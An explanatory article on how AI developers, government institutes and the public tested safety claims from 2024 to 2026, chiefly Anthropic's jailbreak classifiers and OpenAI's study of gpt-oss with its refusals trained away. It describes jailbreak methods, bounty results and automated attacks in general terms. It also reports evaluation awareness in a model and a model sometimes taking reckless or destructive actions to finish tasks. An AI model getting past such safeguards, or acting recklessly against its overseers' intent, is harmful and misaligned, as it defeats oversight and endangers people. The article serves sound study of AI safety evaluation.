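# Company, independent and open adversarial testing of AI safety claims

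## Who tests AI safety claims, and when

AI developers publish safety claims about their models, usually at release and in a system card, which reports the company's tests of a new model. A safety claim is a checkable statement about a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour, the strength of its safeguards (the measures meant to stop misuse) or the overall risk of releasing it. The evidence comes from three sources. Developers test their own models, mostly before release. Outside bodies, including government institutes and nonprofits, examine models that developers give them early access to. Members of the public attack models and safeguards for prize money or for fun.

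From 2024 to 2026, these sources often covered the same model, and their results did not always agree. The cases raise the questions of what each source showed that the others could not, and what happened when they disagreed.

### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes claims of all four kinds. Both are the same underlying model, which Anthropic released in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

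Anthropic claimed that the model cannot stand in for the few world-class specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. The company called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models, and its own evidence is mixed. In a plant-biology exercise, two of three teams of general microbiologists working with the model outscored all three teams that included a specialist. Yet the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but it is hard to prove that a model lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from them.

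Claims about behaviour concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour roughly level with that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported no sign of unexpected coherent goals, but acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Such claims are hard to test because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always express, but thought it unlikely that this had undermined its overall conclusions.

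Anthropic claimed that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity protections is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A single successful attack does not refute that claim, so any dispute depends on how hard the attack was and how much it unlocked.

Anthropic's broadest claim was that the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions, meaning actions the model takes against the intentions of the people responsible for it, was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". No single test can establish this claim, because it rests on an argument that draws on findings about the model's abilities and behaviour and on the company's monitoring and security. A reviewer has to check that argument, as METR (2026) did with the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Terms such as "low" and "very low" also do not correspond to measured values.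 For sixteen days, the risk was given as "low" in the system card's summary and "very low" in the detailed section, until Anthropic corrected the discrepancy.

These claims depend on one another. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and based its safety claim on classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model. Once a developer concedes that a model has a dangerous ability, the safety claim rests on its safeguards, and attacks on them become the main evidence.

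### Classifiers, jailbreaks and uplift

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Fable 5's cyber protection works in two steps. First, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a classifier. The system then uses the results of both to decide whether to block. If it blocks, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

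A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each step of a long operation.

Uplift is what a user can do with the model beyond what other available tools allow, so it depends on the date as well as on the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same output would not help today because every scanner detects the flaw. Experimenters measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. In one trial of Mythos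 5, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet, and outside experts graded what they produced. With groups this small, a trial can detect little besides a large effect.

### From training to public use

During training, a developer saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Almost everyone who can test the model at this stage works for the company, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos 5 to test hacking and autonomous work. Biologists and chemists, including an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, mostly tested an early "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training against harmful answers. Such a version lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse, though it is not the product itself. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous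 abilities but did not compare them directly.

Next, the company's own staff start using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise at this stage, because a misaligned model could act inside the company long before its public release. Until recently, Apollo says, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo is an evaluator that stands to gain access from this argument, but the gap in testing is real enough that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In an earlier attempt to reach this stage, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot behind its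 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Once the final checkpoint is ready, testers have to choose whether to run it with safeguards on or off, depending on the claim they are testing. Anthropic measured hacking ability by running Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The tests would not have measured that ability with safeguards on, because the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that takes over its blocked requests. To test the safeguards themselves, AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber protections. Many other attackers, including paid testing firms and entrants in a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead. A smaller private competition gave entrants Fable 5 itself.

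Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that users could not switch off. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed them and posted screenshots in support. Testing that began before the release was also still under way, with AISI attacking the safeguards on release day. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, and Anthropic had trained a new one for Fable 5 by the end of June, so a test result from launch week may not describe the product a month later.

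### Borderline cases

Company testing covers everything a developer runs or commissions on its own model. This includes work by contractors who attack a set of tasks the company gives them, as the paid firms did with Fable 5. Independent early evaluation is testing or review by an outside body that the developer gives access before or around release.

Control over the method distinguishes independent testing from company testing better than payment does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on the result. OpenAI describes independent evaluation as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. It also invites specialists to try out a model and answer surveys about how much it would help an expert or a novice.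 That exercise is closer to company testing because OpenAI uses the answers in its own assessment.

Government testers such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belong with the independent evaluators. They do not depend on developers' fees, but they too need the developer's cooperation to get early access to a model. Anthropic let AISI decide the scope of its work on Fable 5 and then published AISI's interim findings in Anthropic's own system card.

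Open adversarial testing includes public contests, open bounties and unsolicited attacks by anyone willing. Bounties with restricted entry fall between open and company testing. Anthropic once offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entrants in such bounties have a strong incentive to succeed, but the company sets the target and the rules. If it also picks the entrants, the bounty is company testing carried out by outsiders.

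Tests by rival companies are harder to classify. Amazon builds its own models and also works with Anthropic on software security. In June 2026, its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Such an attack counts as open testing unless the developer arranged it, though a rival company has staff and computing power that a lone hacker lacks.

### How much outsiders get to see

Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Anything more depends on what the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into depth of access, information disclosed and time allowed.

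The depth of a tester's access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads answers, perhaps with the model's written reasoning and with filters switched off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own data). White-box access gives a full view of the internals. Depth matters because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and retraining the model or inspecting its internal states may reveal behaviour that ordinary questioning does not. The evidence for this comes from openly published models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

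A developer can give evaluators information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. It may disclose very little. When METR evaluated one OpenAI model, for example, it received a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With full disclosure, an evaluator would read complete test reports and transcripts, and could check whether a low score reflected a real limit on the model's abilities or a careless test.

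The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can run their existing tests, but they can seldom build new ones or repeat those that failed. In its statement on Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". But longer testing delays release, and a model can change so much in four weeks that the tested version is never released.

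Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Releases with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Releases that hinge on the evaluation |

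By this measure, the one-week evaluations did not meet even the lowest level. But the scheme is a proposal, and the European code does not define "appropriate" access. Companies also have reasons to limit access. A leaked account of a filter's weak points would help attackers, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can contain most of these risks, and that AL2 is already achievable.

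Their scheme does not include freedom to publish, which determines how much of an evaluation other people can use. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require its written approval before assessors publish research from the work. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under Anthropic's terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they cannot check that evidence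 themselves.

### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts third-party assessment by purpose. One purpose is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the company's tests or ask whether they measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. An assessor may also examine the reasoning that leads from test results to the release decision, as METR does when it reviews a risk report. An assessor who reads only documents learns how the designers intended the safeguards to work, but can miss how they work in practice.

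The Forum calls testing the claim by other methods "robustness". The assessor sets its own tasks or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. If different methods lead to the same conclusion, that supports the claim more than repeating the original test would, since a repeat could make the same mistake. The remaining function, supplementation, gives a developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design a test. This can improve company testing considerably, but it doesn't give anyone an independent view of the result.

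The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the firms under assessment, says developers decide when to engage outsiders and how deeply, based on what they judge most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and disclose their financial ties, because outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The Forum also acknowledges that arranged testing, even by skilled outsiders, might miss a new method of attack, and that the most dangerous methods might be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries start to probe the system.

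## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, invited attackers, the general public and government specialists tried to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic built these filters to support the safety claim that they stop universal jailbreaks on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company kept changing the filters between rounds of testing and also changed the wording of the claim.

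### How the classifiers work

Constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the method, gives an example for chemical weapons. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted list includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions.

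A helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse, then writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Other automated steps translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on the mixture. If a new danger emerges, the company can edit the rules and generate fresh training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

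The first design had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and also blocked requests for encoded answers, which the other might not be able to read. The second checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate crossed a threshold. A late warning was of little use because the user could already have read the harmful text.

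### Automated tests

Anthropic had human attackers try to break an early prototype of the classifiers, then ran automated tests on an improved version that refused fewer harmless requests. For the automated tests, it generated jailbreak prompts around ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only those that drew harmful answers from a model without safeguards. Some of these prompts used techniques that Anthropic had left out of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, 86% of the attacks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% worked with the classifiers on. Sharma and colleagues also found that the output classifier reacted too late in about 1% of attempts, after the user would have seen something harmful.

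The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The rise in refusals was small enough that it could have been due to chance, though the effect on chemistry questions was more noticeable.

These results cover attacks that Anthropic already knew how to generate. A person can watch an attack fail, work out why and try something else. At a success rate of 4.4%, somebody who makes thousands of attempts will also get some answers. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions, but testing with human attackers was a better way to find out whether somebody could invent one that did.

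### The invited bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people to take part through the bounty platform HackerOne. It estimated that 183 of them were active.

Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A judge model scored the answers against a checklist of details that commonly appeared in answers given without safeguards.

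Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports. At half detail, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. At full detail, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

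The prototype had a large advantage over any real product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The scoring was also unreliable. Many of the best attacks scored well by producing very long answers, or by rewording the questions so heavily that the answers would have been little use to a weapon-maker. The partial successes therefore probably look more serious than they were.

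One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it. Leaving it out was reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Anthropic later recognised jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

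The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic defends that choice by arguing that people without expertise can't check a model's answers, so they need accurate, detailed help at almost every stage of a long project.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation for a 50-step process. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the attacker gets full detail and 50% with half the detail. The most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they assume full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about five orders of magnitude lower than with an unguarded model.

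Much of that effect comes from the model's assumptions. It assumes that one failed step ends the project, but a real user could ask a follow-up question and try again. It also doesn't cover someone who already has most of the knowledge and needs only one or two answers, so Willison's objection still holds for that case. Anthropic has acknowledged that its protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance, though it considers them less likely.

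### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of the system online. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. It later described the 339 as people who got past the first question, so more people may have tried.

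Four participants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for two who hadn't won the advertised ones. Anthropic estimated that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

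Participants in the public challenge found the jailbreak even though they spent 3,700 hours in total, fewer than Anthropic's best estimate for the invited round. The challenge had more participants and no selection, so it could attract attackers whom Anthropic would not have thought to invite. The demonstration also differed from the prototype. It used classifiers trained specifically on chemical weapons and probably had a more permissive design, since Anthropic had by then found ways to reduce refusals.

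The incentives also differed. In the invited round, participants earned money for partial success and had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail. The public challenge began without cash prizes, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Passing only six or seven levels earned nothing.

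The grader's feedback may have mattered more than the money. Invited participants could usually resubmit a report once after feedback, but public participants could keep trying, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would get no such feedback and would have to test instructions by following them. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps.

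But the challenge was harder than the bounty in one way, because the pass mark on seven of the eight questions was more than half the average score of an unguarded model, and on one it was about 90%. All these conditions changed at once, so the two rounds can't show which mattered most, and luck may partly explain why one round produced a single universal jailbreak and the other produced none.

### Release and government testing

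Anthropic first released the classifiers in a product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that the company's policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they initially covered only biological weapons. The released classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and were designed to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied.

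Before the release, a further invited bounty and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Most produced badly degraded answers, and Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them. To test how well quick repairs work, it trained a classifier on variations of the first half of about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. The success rate of the prompts in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The bounty later became Anthropic's standing programme for attacks on its released systems.

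Meanwhile AISI and CAISI were attacking successive versions with much better access than the bounty participants had. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them prototypes before release, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, details of the system's design and its known flaws, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester can see how close a failed attack came to succeeding, while a bounty participant may learn only that the system blocked it.

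The government teams found several universal jailbreaks. They also built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Other attacks got past early classifiers with hidden instructions or disguised text. Anthropic patched the hidden-instruction weakness and improved its detection of disguised content. It restructured the safeguards in response to one of the universal jailbreaks, because a patch would have stopped only that attack, not others like it.

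Almost everything public about these findings comes from Anthropic. Its account doesn't give the hours spent or the number of attempts, so the government results can't be compared with the bounty results per attempt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the joint work with AISI led to concrete security improvements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for such work: to inform governments about AI risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The second aim favours private reporting, because a developer needs time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. Private reporting also means that the public may learn about a broken safeguard months later, from the company that built it.

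### The January 2026 version

By this time Anthropic knew that its first design had a structural weakness, because the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the request, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Attackers had also found ways to split up a forbidden request so that the input classifier missed it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much two such attacks damaged the model's answers. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Such losses make a jailbreak less useful, but the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find another that damaged the answers less.

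The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, a probe on the model's internal activity screens each exchange first. If the probe raises an alarm, a second stage combines its score with the classifier's, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

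Bounty participants attacked all four designs, trying to get answers to eight CBRN questions, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions at half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
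|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the January 2026 version without finding a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. For the last two designs, Anthropic had also given participants sample questions with marking schemes and raised the rewards for universal methods. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the result more impressive. But even at the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about one universal jailbreak, so finding none is encouraging but not conclusive.

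The bounty recorded 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* had called the same system "production-grade" and claimed that no attack on it had answered all eight questions in comparable detail.

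In February 2026, UK AISI published a stronger, fully automated attack, which it believes is the first of its kind to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

### How the claim changed

In early February 2025, Anthropic reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered" during the invited bounty, but warned that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. Ten days later, after the public challenge, it concluded that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods".

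When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, Anthropic claimed that universal jailbreaks had become "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is a different kind of claim because it allows for successful attacks and depends on how often they appear and how quickly the company responds. It is easier to hold Anthropic to this claim, provided that someone records the days on which such jailbreaks are available.

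In January 2026 Anthropic returned to wording closer to its original claim, announcing that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" in the new system. It wrote that the first generation "came close", with one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty. That jailbreak actually came from the public challenge, and the paper behind the announcement reports four more against a later build of the same design. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, then described the January result as the first time Anthropic's defences had achieved zero universal jailbreaks, although the invited bounty had also ended with none.

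The definition of "universal" also varied. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, and Cunningham and colleagues restated this as "a majority". In practice, both teams required an answer to every question on the list. The one high-risk flaw in the January 2026 system allowed answers to six or seven questions out of eight at half detail or better. That is a majority, so Anthropic's count of zero universal jailbreaks depends on the stricter rule.

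## OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. OpenAI therefore gave up the option, which Anthropic had with its classifiers, of changing its safeguards each time somebody broke them. Before the release, OpenAI tested the larger model and asked outsiders to review its methods. On release day, it opened a public contest to find faults in the smaller one.

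### Why refusals prove little

A company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

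Users of open weights can switch off any filter that comes with the model. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight language models, and that with enough data and training, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious.

Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the expert baseline of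 about 20%.

OpenAI therefore made claims about what the model could do without its refusals. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI had retrained it in those areas. OpenAI also claimed that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. "High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, it means a model gives novices meaningful uplift towards creating a known biological threat.

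### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. The researchers simulated this attacker by training gpt-oss further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants.

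OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. They never released either version. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High capability threshold. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

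| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
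| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Retraining made much less difference to hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing hardly helped. On professional-level exercises, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but probably not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

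The comparison with other open models was unequal, because OpenAI did not retrain them or give them the same tools. That bias works against OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier. If DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could do better than their scores suggest, gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had. But the claim rested largely on the scores of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out partway through the study. Before that, OpenAI had compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. A competitor's release can thus make it easier to claim that a model adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a series of releases, each only a little better than the last, could bring open models to High capability.

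The error in the claim about High capability is probably in the other direction, since methods OpenAI didn't try could have raised the model's capability above the level it measured. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody restored the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues found some evidence that leaving this material out mattered little, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had contained more biology. This result supports the study's estimate of the model's maximum capability, but it also means that the filtering had not made the model noticeably safer.

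### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, but not to repeat the experiment. It later explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. This is a fair practical point, but if the attacker in the study could do the retraining with a seven-figure budget, a well-funded government institute could presumably attempt it too, given enough time.

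The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) describes the scope of the review as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the retraining or the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

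OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. The table covers METR's six urgent recommendations and the three urgent ones OpenAI turned down.

| Recommendation | Outcome | What OpenAI did, or why it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA results | Adopted | Fixed a version that had overstated scores, reran the models and added TroubleshootingBench |
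| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Adopted | Added lab procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Adopted | Added plots for some of the tests |
| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing | Adopted | Defined them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Adopted | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
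| Publish clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Partly adopted, according to METR | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |
| Let the model choose among several candidate answers or actions in every test | Refused | Had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, as an imperfect match for real lab work | Refused | It measured something no other test did, and wider changes were out of scope |
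| Estimate how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse | Refused | Closed models rarely refused these tests, so the result would reveal little |

The review changed the evidence. Before it, according to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The evidence therefore relied heavily on ProtocolQA, and an early version of that test was faulty. TroubleshootingBench gave OpenAI a second test of practical lab skill on which both o3 and gpt-oss fell short of experts.

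METR and OpenAI still disagree about whether OpenAI implemented METR's recommendation on the criteria for High. OpenAI says it did, and counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, probably because it excludes this one. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

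Without the thresholds, outsiders can check the models' scores but can't check OpenAI's judgment of whether the models passed. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, for example, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%, so whether the models passed depends on which score OpenAI uses as the threshold. OpenAI also described the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score in the paper and as a consensus score in the model card.

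A review of method can find a faulty test, a missing comparison or an unrealistic attacker before the developer runs the experiment, but it cannot establish that the developer ran the experiment as described or that another team would not have got further. The transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, and it judged OpenAI's follow-up on gpt-oss itself from the published paper. METR also had no mandate to consider actors with larger budgets. A biology company, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then use without needing the same budget.

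SecureBio tested the retrained model rather than only reviewing the method. On its automated tests, the model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI reports that the model was less reliable and thorough than o3 across SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual attacks. These results support OpenAI's scores, but they can't show whether OpenAI had retrained the model as well as an attacker could, because SecureBio tested the version OpenAI gave it.

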